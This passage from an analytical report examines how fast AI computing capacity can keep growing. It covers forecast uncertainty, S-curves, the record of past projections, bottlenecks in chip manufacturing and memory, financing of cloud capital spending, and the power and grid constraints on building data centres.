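The starting level is uncertain as well. If the two errors are independent, they combine on a logarithmic scale. Let u₀ be half the width of the interval for the logarithm of today's level, and u_g the same for the logarithm of the growth factor. After t years the half-width is

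$$u(t) = \sqrt{u_0^2 + t^2 u_g^2}.$$

Suppose today's level is known to within a factor of 1.4 either way, so that u₀ ≈ 0.35. The growth-rate interval of 2.7× to 4.1× gives u_g ≈ 0.21. The projection is accurate to within a factor of 1.5 either way after one year, 2 after three years and 3 after five. Uncertainty about today's level causes most of the error at first, but uncertainty about the growth rate causes most of it from the second year onwards.

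Uncertainty about the growth rate affects the projected level in a given year more than the projected date of reaching a given level. A hundredfold increase takes 3.3 years at 4.1× a year and 4.6 years at 2.7×, a difference of 16 months. Projecting a hundredfold increase within three to five years is therefore safer than projecting a figure for a particular year.

Dates become very uncertain, however, when they depend on the gap between two similar growth rates. In the earlier example, a training run starts with 2% of world capacity and runs lengthen 1.4× a year. Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth in training compute is 4× to 6× a year. The central figures imply that the run reaches 100% of capacity in 11 years, but it takes about 7 years at 6× growth and 29 at 4×.

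These intervals also leave out the chance that growth changes, because they measure only how well a line fits past data. The interval of 2.7× to 4.1× describes the average rate since 2022. The rate since 2024 is 2.5×, which is below that range, so the interval would already have been wrong as a forecast.

### Exponentials and S-curves

Many things that grow exponentially at first slow down as they approach a limit, and their growth traces an S-curve. The simplest version is the logistic curve. If Q is the quantity and K its ceiling, the growth rate is

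$$\frac{1}{Q}\frac{dQ}{dt} = k\left(1 - \frac{Q}{K}\right),$$

where k is the rate at the very beginning. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is almost at full speed. At 50% it has halved. The table compares an exponential growing 2.5× a year with a logistic curve that has the same initial rate, both starting from 1% of the ceiling.

| Years | Exponential (% of ceiling) | S-curve (% of ceiling) | Exponential too high by |
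|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 1.05× |
| 3 | 16 | 14 | 1.15× |
| 4 | 39 | 28 | 1.4× |
| 5 | 98 | 50 | 2× |
| 6 | 244 | 71 | 3.4× |

The curves stay within a factor of 1.4 of each other for four years, but two years later the exponential is 3.4 times too high. Most of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips and quarters have 90% intervals of about 1.5× either way, so it would be hard to tell the curves apart in the first four years with data of that quality. A good fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that the ceiling is far away, and an analyst has to look directly for limits in factories, power supplies and budgets.

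*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* compares AI's growth with the peak growth of some earlier technologies. Mobile phone adoption grew 2× a year from 1980 to 1987, solar capacity 1.5× from 2001 to 2010, and human genome sequencing 3.3× from 2008 to 2015. Each of these rates covers only seven to nine years. Sequencing grew about 4,300-fold in seven years, and another seven at the same rate would have brought the total increase to about 18-million-fold.

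Forecasters can also conclude too early that exponential growth is ending, because a slower year may be the start of an S-curve or just ordinary noise around an exponential. Epoch AI noted that Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed from 10× a year to 7× since July 2025, and reasonably warned that rates this high often fall as companies grow. But in the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion, a rate of about 80× a year if it had continued.

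### How past forecasts turned out

Some simple projections of AI infrastructure have been very accurate over short horizons. Epoch AI's trend put capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $155.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026. The companies spent $156.1 billion, according to the June 1, 2026 issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in April 2025, looked further ahead. It projected that the world stock of 10 million H100-equivalents would grow 2.25× a year, reaching 100 million by the end of 2027. That rate combined a 1.35× annual improvement in chips with a 1.65× annual increase in production. At 2.25× a year, the stock would be 28 to 34 million by mid-2026, depending on whether the 10 million refers to January or April 2025. Epoch AI's figures imply about 33 million, so the forecast was still on track after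 more than a year.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), from the same month, was less accurate over a similar period. It extended trends since 2019 to project that the leading machine in 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. In those trends, performance grew 2.5× a year. Starting from Colossus 1 in February 2025, that rate gives about 960,000 H100-equivalents for November 2026, but Colossus 2 had 1.5 million. Extrapolating from the long window since 2019 understated the pace of construction, though one unusually large site may account for much of the difference.

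Epoch AI's 2024 study is the most useful to check because it covered both the supply of compute and its use. Epoch examined whether training compute could keep growing about 4× a year. It concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, but left open whether anyone would pay for them.

Supply has grown faster than in that study's central case. The study projected that AI data centres in the United States would grow from about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 30 in 2030, which implies 8 gigawatts in mid-2026. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the world's AI power demand at tens of gigawatts. About 72% of the computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States, so even a world total of 20 gigawatts would imply roughly 14 there. The study also found that campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts would likely be possible by 2030, and Epoch AI put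 the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle at 1.1 gigawatts in mid-2026.

The study estimated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalent chips, and that this would require about 100 million worldwide if one developer could get a fifth of them. At current growth, the world's stock would pass that number in the second half of 2027. Even if the requirement refers to a single year's production, the industry would meet it in 2028.

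The projected growth in chip production is harder to score. The study's forecast was that output of dies, the pieces of silicon inside chips, would rise by 30% to 100% a year. Between the first three quarters of 2024 and the same period of 2025, the number of Nvidia chips sold rose by 25%. But a Blackwell chip contains two dies where its predecessor had one, so the number of dies roughly doubled, and total computing power rose 2.9×. The forecast was therefore too high if measured by chips, about right by dies and much too low by computing power.

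The largest known training run has not kept up with supply. Meta's Llama 3.1 took 4 × 10^25 FLOP in mid-2024, and growth of 4× a year from there gives 1.6 × 10^26 in July 2025. Grok 4 took three times that much. By December 2026, the same trend gives 1.1 × 10^27, more than double Grok 4's compute, but no run larger than Grok 4's is publicly known. Getting from Grok 4's level to 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030 would now take growth of about 4.5× a year.

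Developers may have trained larger models in secret. But the study also assumed that developers would use about 80% of their compute to train new models, whereas OpenAI used only about half of its compute for research in 2025 and the rest to serve users. Final training runs usually take less than half of that research compute. The forecast was accurate about how much compute the industry would build but, as far as public data show, less accurate about how developers would use it.

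### Making a defensible projection

A projection should state its unit, whether it describes sales or stock, and which years the growth rate comes from. The best way to project a stock is to project sales and add them to the existing stock. By mid-2026 the stock was about 33 million H100-equivalents, of which the industry had sold 20 million in the previous year. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, the stock reaches 210 million by mid-2028. If they grow 2× a year, it reaches 154 million, and if they stay flat, 73 million. The range should include the flat case because a confidence interval fitted to a boom will leave it out.

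The 2.5× rate can support a forecast of the level only about two years ahead, because it is based on less than three years of data. A longer projection needs a reason to expect the growth to last, such as signed orders or sites under construction, and a list of events that would end it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that current trends can probably continue to the end of the decade. It identifies a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible causes of a slowdown, and the automation of AI research as a possible cause of faster growth.

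Forecasters should also convert any longer projection into money and physical quantities. Sales growing 2.5× a year would reach about 2 billion H100-equivalents in the year to mid-2031. Nvidia's newest chips cost about $17,000 per H100-equivalent in late 2025. If performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49× a year, the chips sold in the year to mid-2031 would cost nearly $4 trillion, excluding buildings and electricity. By comparison, all AI capital spending in 2026, including data centres, is approaching $1 trillion.

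## What limits the supply of chips and the money to buy them?

For new capacity to keep growing 2.5× a year, a small group of manufacturers must expand plants that take years to build, and their customers must each year spend about 1.7 times as much as the year before. In late 2026, plant capacity limits growth more than money does, and memory is probably the scarcest part. Buyers can probably find the money for 2027, but this gets much harder from 2028 because the largest cloud companies already spend about as much on equipment and buildings as their businesses bring in.

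### Lithography and wafers

To make AI chips, lithography machines project patterns onto thin discs of silicon called wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML (2026) put its capacity at around 65 of these machines in 2026, planned to add 30% for 2027, and was looking into another 30% for 2028. Those increases would bring capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

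By October ASML had concluded that this would not fully meet demand in either year. It began building a large expansion in Eindhoven in September, but the first phase will not be complete until 2029, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026).

Chip output can grow faster than 30% a year even if machine sales grow at only that rate. Output depends on all the machines chipmakers own, and they can upgrade old machines much more quickly than they can get new ones. ASML's next EUV model, due in early 2027, will process up to 260 wafers an hour instead of 230. Each new generation of AI chips also provides more computing power per wafer.

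Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, including Nvidia's. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, quoted by SemiWiki, says a new factory (a fab) takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. A fab started today would therefore reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031. Any extra wafers in 2027 and 2028 have to come from fabs TSMC has already started or from better use of existing ones.

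TSMC names its manufacturing processes in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones. In its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC said three new 3-nanometre fabs would start volume production, in Tainan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the second half, and in Japan in 2028. By October it had narrowed the Arizona date to the third quarter and added another Tainan fab for the first half of 2028, according to UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). It also expected its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027. Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* reports that TSMC is building and equipping around 20 fabs at once, compared with four or five in the past.

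TSMC's investment budget for 2026 is $60 billion to $64 billion, about 1.5 times what it spent in 2025. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the increase was mainly due to rising demand, but that tool prices had also gone up. Some of the increase therefore pays for higher prices rather than extra capacity.

In the meantime, TSMC is converting 5-nanometre tools to make 3-nanometre chips, and a larger share of its output is going to AI. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose from 61% of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 66% in the second, while smartphones fell from 26% to 22%. That shift can supply AI for a few more years at most.

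It is unclear how much the shortage of lithography machines will slow TSMC. Its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in July that the company foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans, because it arranges tools with suppliers well in advance. ASML's warning came three months later. Both could be right if TSMC ordered early and the shortage falls on its rivals and the memory makers.

### Memory

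AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because ordinary memory is too slow to keep them supplied with data. HBM consists of stacks of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, placed right beside the processor. SK hynix of South Korea has almost half of the HBM market, according to figures from the bank Nomura cited in Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). Samsung and the American company Micron supply most of the rest.

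SK hynix says customers want twice as much HBM as it can deliver. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) reported that the company described its DRAM and HBM on its October results call as effectively sold out through 2029, counting volumes still under negotiation. Signed long-term contracts cover a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

The memory maker SK hynix (2026) expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, because the newest processes are difficult and new plants take a long time to build. Its M15X plant should be fully operational by the end of 2026, according to Hardwareluxx's *Speicherboom* (2026), and the company plans much higher investment in 2027. SK hynix has an interest in persuading customers that shortages will last, but customers are signing contracts of up to five years.

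### Packaging and servers

Advanced packaging joins the processor and its memory stacks into one unit. TSMC's method, called CoWoS, mounts them side by side on a piece of silicon with very fine wiring, which sits on a larger base called a substrate. Wei said in July that tight packaging capacity was limiting customers' growth. TSMC is developing a cheaper alternative, which was then about a year away from being ready for customers to use in production.

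TSMC sets aside 10% to 20% of its budget, or $6 billion to $13 billion in 2026, for packaging, testing, mask-making and other items. Nvidia is also paying other companies to expand. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) lists agreements worth nearly $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor and further billions for its competitor SPIL. The substrate maker Kinsus is due to raise the capacity it reserves for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its present level.

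Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn then assemble the packaged chips into servers and racks, which is the quickest stage to expand. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Large cloud companies got the systems running in about a month, half the time they needed for the previous generation. But a rack also needs many cheaper parts, and some are in short supply too. Wei named power-management chips, which TSMC makes with decades-old processes.

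### Why the slowest stage sets the growth rate

A finished AI chip needs something from every stage, so a surplus at one stage can't make up for a shortage at another. If stage i can supply Kᵢ units a year and each chip needs aᵢ of them, the number of finished chips is

$$Q = \min_i \frac{K_i}{a_i}.$$

Suppose this year there are enough wafers for 12 million AI chips, packaging for 11 million and memory for 10 million, so factories can finish only 10 million. Next year wafer capacity grows 1.5×, packaging 1.8× and memory 1.3×.

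| Millions of AI chips a year | Wafers | Packaging | Memory | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 12 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Next year | 18 | 20 | 13 | 13 |
| Next year, if memory doubles | 18 | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Next year, if each chip needs 30% more memory | 18 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Output grows 1.3×, the same as memory, and the extra wafers and packaging go to waste. If memory makers double their capacity instead, output grows only 1.8×, because wafers become the limit. In the last row, a new chip has 30% more memory and the number of finished chips doesn't grow at all, though each chip may be much more useful.

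This is why Wei welcomed a competing packaging method from Intel. Customers who can get their chips packaged elsewhere can buy more of TSMC's wafers, which make up most of its business.

The main bottleneck changes over time. In January 2026, TSMC's management considered its own wafer supply the main bottleneck for AI, ahead of electricity, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. By July, packaging was holding customers back, and chip-testing machines were also in short supply. TSMC moves money to whichever step is short, whether in wafer production or packaging. When every company in the supply chain does this, the stages end up with similar capacities, so expanding one stage gains little before another becomes the limit.

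The stages also compete for the same inputs. Memory makers accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and each lithography machine they buy is unavailable to TSMC and other processor makers. HBM stacks sit on a base chip that TSMC can make with its 3-nanometre process, so making more memory can leave fewer wafers for processors.

### Which stage binds now

Memory is the most likely limit on chip supply in late 2026. Buyers pay the largest markup for whatever is scarcest, and profit margins suggest that this is memory. SK hynix, which makes memory, had an operating margin of 80% in the third quarter, compared with 58.7% at TSMC, which makes processors. Nvidia's purchase commitments also point to memory. They rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, and the company attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear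 memory contracts.

The evidence for HBM in particular is weaker. World Journal's *SK海力士財報狂 上季獲利激增逾6倍 喊記憶體短缺至2030年* (2026) quotes a Counterpoint Research analyst who attributes most of the surge in SK hynix's profits to ordinary DRAM and storage chips. But HBM is made of DRAM, so it competes with ordinary DRAM for the same production lines.

Memory is also not far ahead of the other stages. On TSMC's July call, an analyst assumed that demand for the company's most advanced chips was 30% to 50% above supply and asked whether the real gap was larger. Wei gave no number but said the gap was very big. All such figures for unmet demand are probably too high, because buyers in a shortage ask for more than they need. Wei said each customer was truthful, but "you put all the truth together, it's not a truth". TSMC checks the progress of its customers' data centres to make sure its chips will not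 end up in storage.

Nvidia still expects to get enough parts for another year of fast growth. It forecasts a 75% rise in revenue for its 2028 financial year, which starts in early 2027. If each dollar buys 1.49 times as much performance as a year earlier, the computing power it sells would grow 2.6×, in line with the recent trend. Nvidia has $203 billion of supply commitments scheduled for that year. At its expected gross margin of 72% to 73%, those inputs would support roughly $740 billion in sales, 1.6 times its annualized revenue in the October quarter. Nvidia has therefore probably ordered most of what it needs for 2027, though its suppliers still have to deliver.

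### What growth of 2.5× a year costs

With new capacity growing 2.5× a year and performance per dollar improving 1.49×, spending must grow by a factor of

$$\frac{2.5}{1.49} \approx 1.68$$

a year, which means doubling about every 16 months. So far it has. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts capital spending by the large cloud companies at $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. That is growth of 1.7× and then 1.9×.

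Analysts do not expect this to last. The table compares their consensus forecast with the spending that 2.5× growth would require, assuming that spending on buildings and power equipment rises in proportion to spending on chips.

| Year | Needed for 2.5× growth | Analysts' consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.2 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| 2029 | $3.7 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
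| 2030 | $6.2 trillion | $1.2 trillion |

If spending follows analysts' consensus forecast, new capacity in 2030 would be about 8 times that of 2026, whereas growth of 2.5× a year would make it 39 times as large. But the consensus has a poor record. Its forecast for 2026 spending rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026), citing Reuters. Forecasts of flat spending several years out probably reflect analysts' caution more than knowledge of the companies' plans.

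Rising memory prices could increase spending further. Macquarie, a bank, estimates that memory makes up about a third of AI data-centre spending and expects prices for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to more than double in 2027. If all memory doubled in price within a year, the same equipment would cost a third more. The yearly gain in performance per dollar would shrink from 1.49× to about 1.12×, and spending would have to grow 2.2× to keep capacity on trend. The real effect should be smaller, since HBM is only part of memory spending. Nvidia has been absorbing higher component costs to honour existing orders, but it plans new prices for its 2028 financial year.

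### Cash flow and debt

Until recently the cloud companies could pay for all this themselves. Epoch AI compared the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before any investment. According to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, Epoch AI found that spending was growing about 70% a year and cash flow about 23%. If those trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

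After that the gap widens quickly, because the ratio of spending to cash flow grows 1.38× a year (1.70/1.23). If both were about $750 billion in 2026 and the trends continued, the companies would need about $350 billion of outside money in 2027 and $1 trillion in 2028. The actual need could be larger, because Epoch's measure covers only cash purchases of property and equipment, not data centres that companies lease and pay for over many years.

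They have already begun raising money. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares. The five companies issued $121 billion of US corporate bonds in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, according to Bank of America figures cited in *The Crossover* (scenarica, 2026). Morgan Stanley projects that all issuers together will sell $570 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. Amazon's free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) fell to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026, from about $26 billion a year earlier.

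All five companies are profitable, and all but Oracle hold large cash reserves. But a company that borrows to expand, rather than using its own money, depends on conditions in the bond market. In October, worries about further interest-rate rises by the US Federal Reserve were hurting AI shares, according to The Business Times' *TSMC posts 6th straight quarter of record profit* (2026).

Nvidia has taken on some of the risk. It could have to pay up to $118 billion under its guarantees, including $105 billion in credit support for a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases. The guarantees help customers borrow more cheaply than they could alone. But if AI demand fell sharply, Nvidia could lose sales and have to cover its customers' debts at the same time.

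AI developers have also committed to spending large sums. In a November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is 13 times a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter.

### Whether revenue can support the spending

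Anthropic also provides the best evidence that revenue can keep up. Its third-quarter revenue was 12 times higher than a year earlier and 47% higher than in the previous quarter. Four more quarters of 47% growth would bring annual revenue to about $320 billion, and the commitments would then equal less than three years of revenue. In an August case study of Anthropic's build-out, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. Buyers across the industry have kept ordering even as the price of using AI chips has risen.

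However, Anthropic's quarterly growth had been 144% one quarter earlier. It also had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. A company in that position can meet its commitments only if growth stays very fast or investors keep funding it.

The cloud companies' accounts look worse. Futuriom's *Hyperscaler AI Spending Doubts Rising* (2026) calculates that revenue at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft grew by an average of 16.5% in 2025, while capital spending grew 60%. For 2026 it projects revenue growth of 15.5% and capital spending growth of 80%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because most of these companies' revenue comes from older businesses such as advertising and retail, which hide the growth in AI sales. Revenue also arrives after the spending, once a data centre is running.

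By a rough calculation, the cloud companies' $1.2 trillion of spending in 2025 and 2026 would need to bring in around $270 billion a year after running costs. This assumes that the equipment and buildings last six years on average and that investors want a 10% annual return, which together require about $23 a year for every $100 spent. According to Reuters figures in The Next Web, the five largest companies' operating cash flow is expected to rise by about $340 billion between 2025 and 2027. That would be enough only if most of the rise came from the new data centres rather than from businesses that would have grown anyway.

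So the spending to date is only just defensible, and continuing to increase it by 1.7× a year is a much bigger bet. Epoch AI estimates that total AI capital spending in 2026 is almost 1% of the world's economic output. Four more years of 1.7× growth would take it to around 7%, even allowing for ordinary economic growth. Investors would put up that much only if AI were already making the whole economy grow faster.

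Investment could start to fall before the money runs out. S&P Global (2026) argues that an investment cycle turns when the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. A few boards of directors could cause that turn, since analysts expect Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to account for 52% of all capital spending by S&P 500 companies by 2028, up from 30% in 2025.

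If spending fell, new capacity would fall by a smaller percentage, because the drop in spending would also end the shortages that have pushed up prices. At its current costs, SK hynix could halve its memory prices and still have an operating margin of 60%. If memory is a third of the cost of a data centre, halving its price would let each dollar buy about 20% more computing power.

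## What limits the building and powering of data centres?

AI chips need a building, cooling and electricity. Contractors can finish the building in about two years, but getting electricity to a data centre in the United States takes four years on average, and a large gas turbine ordered now may not run until 2032 or later. Developers have avoided much of this delay by applying for power early or generating their own, and delays at the largest sites of 2026 have mostly been months rather than years. Power will probably slow growth more towards the end of the decade, but is unlikely to stop it.

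### The steps and what each one waits for

A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. A developer building a site that uses that much power has to do some jobs in sequence, but the slowest ones can start before anyone clears the land.

| Step | Typical time | What it waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Design, zoning and environmental permits | varies by place | a choice of land |
| Grid connection | about 4 years (US average) | an application |
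| Large transformers | 2 to 4 years | an order |
| Large gas turbine, if the site makes its own power | about 5 years, then up to 18 months to install | an order |
| Building shell | 18 to 24 months | permits |
| Cooling, racks and networking | about 5 months | a roof |
| Full operation | – | all of the above |

*How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives the times for the shell and the grid connection, and cites the property firm JLL for the grid connection time. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's median of more than four years is for power plants waiting to connect, so it doesn't apply to data centres. Giga Energy, a builder that advertises faster methods, puts construction at 12 to 24 months and testing at another 3 to 6.

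Suppose a developer breaks ground, orders transformers and applies for a grid connection on the same day. The transformers take 30 months. The site can open after

$$\max(24 + 5,\ 30,\ 48) = 48\ \text{months},$$

and the finished building stands empty for a year and a half. If the developer had applied to the grid 18 months before breaking ground, the site would open 30 months after construction began, with the building and the transformers ready at almost the same time.

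Developers install the chips last. They order them long in advance, but chips in storage lose value quickly as better ones come out. Training can begin once enough racks are running and connected, which may be long before the campus is complete.

### Why the largest sites take about two years

Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, half the average wait for power. This figure is shorter mainly because Epoch AI counts from the first visible land clearing or construction, which leaves out any time the developer had already spent waiting for electricity.

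The analysts measure build time up to the first sign that the site is drawing power, or until images show a finished building with cooling and power equipment. When there is little evidence, they assume that operation begins 150 days after the roof is complete, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing by then. Adding those 150 days to the time it takes to build a typical shell gives 23 to 29 months, so the biggest developers build somewhat faster than usual.

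They also open their campuses in stages. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, had no computing capacity in June 2025, 130,000 H100-equivalents in September, 250,000 in December and 510,000 the following May. Contractors were still working on later buildings while the first ones ran. Epoch AI found that the time from the start of construction to a full gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years.

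xAI began work on Colossus 2 around February 2025 and planned to reach a gigawatt in 12 months. It saved time by starting from an existing warehouse and bringing in its own gas turbines. The site had 280,000 H100-equivalents by October 2025 and 560,000 by April 2026, and Epoch AI expected 1.1 million in July. The site therefore probably took about 16 months to reach a gigawatt, which is still very fast.

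Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana is a more ordinary case, though much larger. Epoch AI's record of the site starts in December 2024, and in June 2026 Epoch still expected it to have no computing capacity at the end of that year. The site is projected to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, about three years after the record starts.

### Transformers and grid connections

Power lines carry electricity at high voltage, and transformers in a site's substation lower the voltage. A site with its own power plant may also need generator step-up transformers, which raise the voltage for transmission.

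Transformers and switchgear are scarce. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* gives average lead times for the second quarter of 2025 of 128 weeks for power transformers, 143 for generator step-up units and 44 for switchgear, the equipment that connects and disconnects circuits. Transformer waits had not shortened much by March 2026, when Hitachi Energy, the largest transformer maker, put them at more than 30 months (Nikkei Asia, *US energy demand surges on data centers, factories, renewables and EV charging*, 2026). In May, pv magazine (2026) reported that the consultancy PwC estimated waits of up to four years for the highest-capacity units.

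US demand for generator step-up transformers rose 274% between 2019 and 2025, and demand for substation transformers rose 116%. Power transformer prices have risen 77% since 2019, according to Power Magazine. Higher prices encourage manufacturers to expand, but expansion is slow. Some of the machines in a transformer factory take two to four years to arrive, a Hitachi Energy executive said in pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026). Large transformers are often built to order, so factories also need engineers with specific training. A new factory approved today is unlikely to add much supply before 2029.

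Waits for grid connections vary more. Latitude Media (2025) reported average waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, and ten years in the Netherlands. If a site needs a new transmission line, that alone takes four to eight years in advanced economies, according to the International Energy Agency. Developers therefore build where power is easiest to get. Epoch AI notes that some of the largest planned US sites are in the Midwest and the South, which tend to have more natural gas and less red tape.

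Part of the wait for a grid connection comes from the studies that utilities must do first. They have to work out how each large customer would affect thousands of connected parts of the grid, and they are out of practice after about 25 years of little growth in demand, as the consultant Rob Gramlich explains in Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*. Developers make this harder by asking for larger connections than they need at first and by proposing projects they never build.

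Changing the rules could therefore shorten the wait without any new equipment. In June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users. But the orders do not themselves change any tariff, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*.

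### Gas turbines

Developers that give up on grid power usually turn to natural gas, but the wait for large gas turbines is even longer. GE Vernova (2026), one of the three main makers, said in July 2026 that by the end of the year it would be mostly sold out through 2030 and more than half sold out for 2031. A large turbine can take another 18 months to start operating after it ships, so the company expects units shipped in 2030 and 2031 to come into service in 2032 and 2033. Utility Dive reports that Siemens and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries are also taking reservations four to five years ahead.

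GE Vernova reported that it had 116 gigawatts of gas turbines under contract in July 2026. It was raising output to 20 gigawatts a year and planned to reach 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030. If it makes 27 gigawatts in 2029, halfway between those two targets, its total output from July 2026 to the end of 2030 will be about 111 gigawatts, slightly less than it already had under contract.

GE Vernova's queue has grown since July. By December the company was selling several slots for 2032, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*. Some of this demand could disappear, because 63 of the 116 gigawatts in the July queue were reservations that customers had not yet turned into orders.

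Data centres account for only about 20% of GE Vernova's contracted gigawatts. Utilities and other traditional customers hold the rest, though some of them will use the turbines to supply data centres. Data centre developers are therefore competing with the whole power industry for turbines, but they are rich enough to outbid most of it.

### Opposition and shortages of workers

On 3 November 2026, US voters rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Arshad reports. In a University of Pennsylvania survey that summer, 61% of adults opposed new data centres in their area. The ballot result probably overstates how hard it is to build in general, since measures appear mainly where residents are already angry. But developers can't easily avoid residents. According to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), 19 of the 21 large AI sites being built in the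 United States are within 65 kilometres of a city with at least 100,000 residents.

Much of the complaint is about electricity bills, with some justification. A Cornell University study of four US grids found that data centres paid $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs caused by their growth in 2025. It also estimated that data centres raised wholesale electricity prices by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area. Developers could remove some of the opposition by paying the remaining costs of roughly $5 billion, which is under 1% of what the large cloud companies are spending in 2026.

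Some places have stopped new projects. Dublin's grid operator paused new data-centre connections until 2028, and dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Stromhunger* mentions construction freezes in parts of the United States. Freezes mostly move projects elsewhere, but the developers then have to join another queue.

Shortages of skilled workers are harder to measure. AT&T's chief executive, John Stankey, said in November 2026 that AI had created a need for 200,000 fibre and telecommunications workers. GE Vernova began hiring and training factory staff about a year before increasing output. Its customers also have to find construction firms that can build power plants, and some are lining up contractors for the early 2030s.

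Kathryn Burke of the insurance broker Marsh expects 50% to 60% of data-centre projects to take longer than the one to two years that developers plan for. In 2025, the IEA estimated that grid constraints could delay around 20% of the capacity planned worldwide by 2030. Burke's figure is higher partly because it covers every cause of delay and measures delay against developers' optimistic schedules.

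### Ways round the wait

On-site gas plants are the most common alternative to the grid. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* cites an Epoch AI estimate of about $3.5 billion for a gas plant to power a 1-gigawatt site, and gives a cost of around $30 billion per gigawatt for the data centre itself. These figures are a few years old, and turbine prices have risen since.

A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators for breakdowns and sudden peaks. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, IEA, 2026) finds that on-site gas plants have to be 30% to 70% larger than the demand they serve. That would raise the cost to between $4.6 billion and $6 billion, or 15% to 20% of the data centre's cost.

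Developers can afford much more than that. At the rate of return assumed in the previous section, a $30 billion site has to bring in about $7 billion a year after running costs, or nearly $0.6 billion a month. A developer could pay $12 billion for a power plant that normally costs $6 billion and come out ahead if the site opened more than about ten months earlier as a result. This holds only if the site earns that much and its chips are ready.

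Most of the on-site power plants proposed for data centres don't exist yet. *The IEA Weighs in*, a summary by someone who reviewed the agency's previous AI report, says developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site capacity but have only 5.6 gigawatts under construction. Spencer and Singh expect 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to be powering data centres by 2030.

Turbines derived from jet engines are a quicker source of power. They can start running about six months after shipping. In an example from GE Vernova chief executive Scott Strazik, a small turbine ships two years before a large one and takes a year less to install, so the site gets power three years sooner. Developers often use small turbines until the large ones arrive. GE Vernova shipped 16 in the second quarter of 2026 and took orders for 61, so this queue is growing too. Small turbines, mobile generators and fuel cells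 all cost more per unit of power, according to Strazik in Utility Dive.

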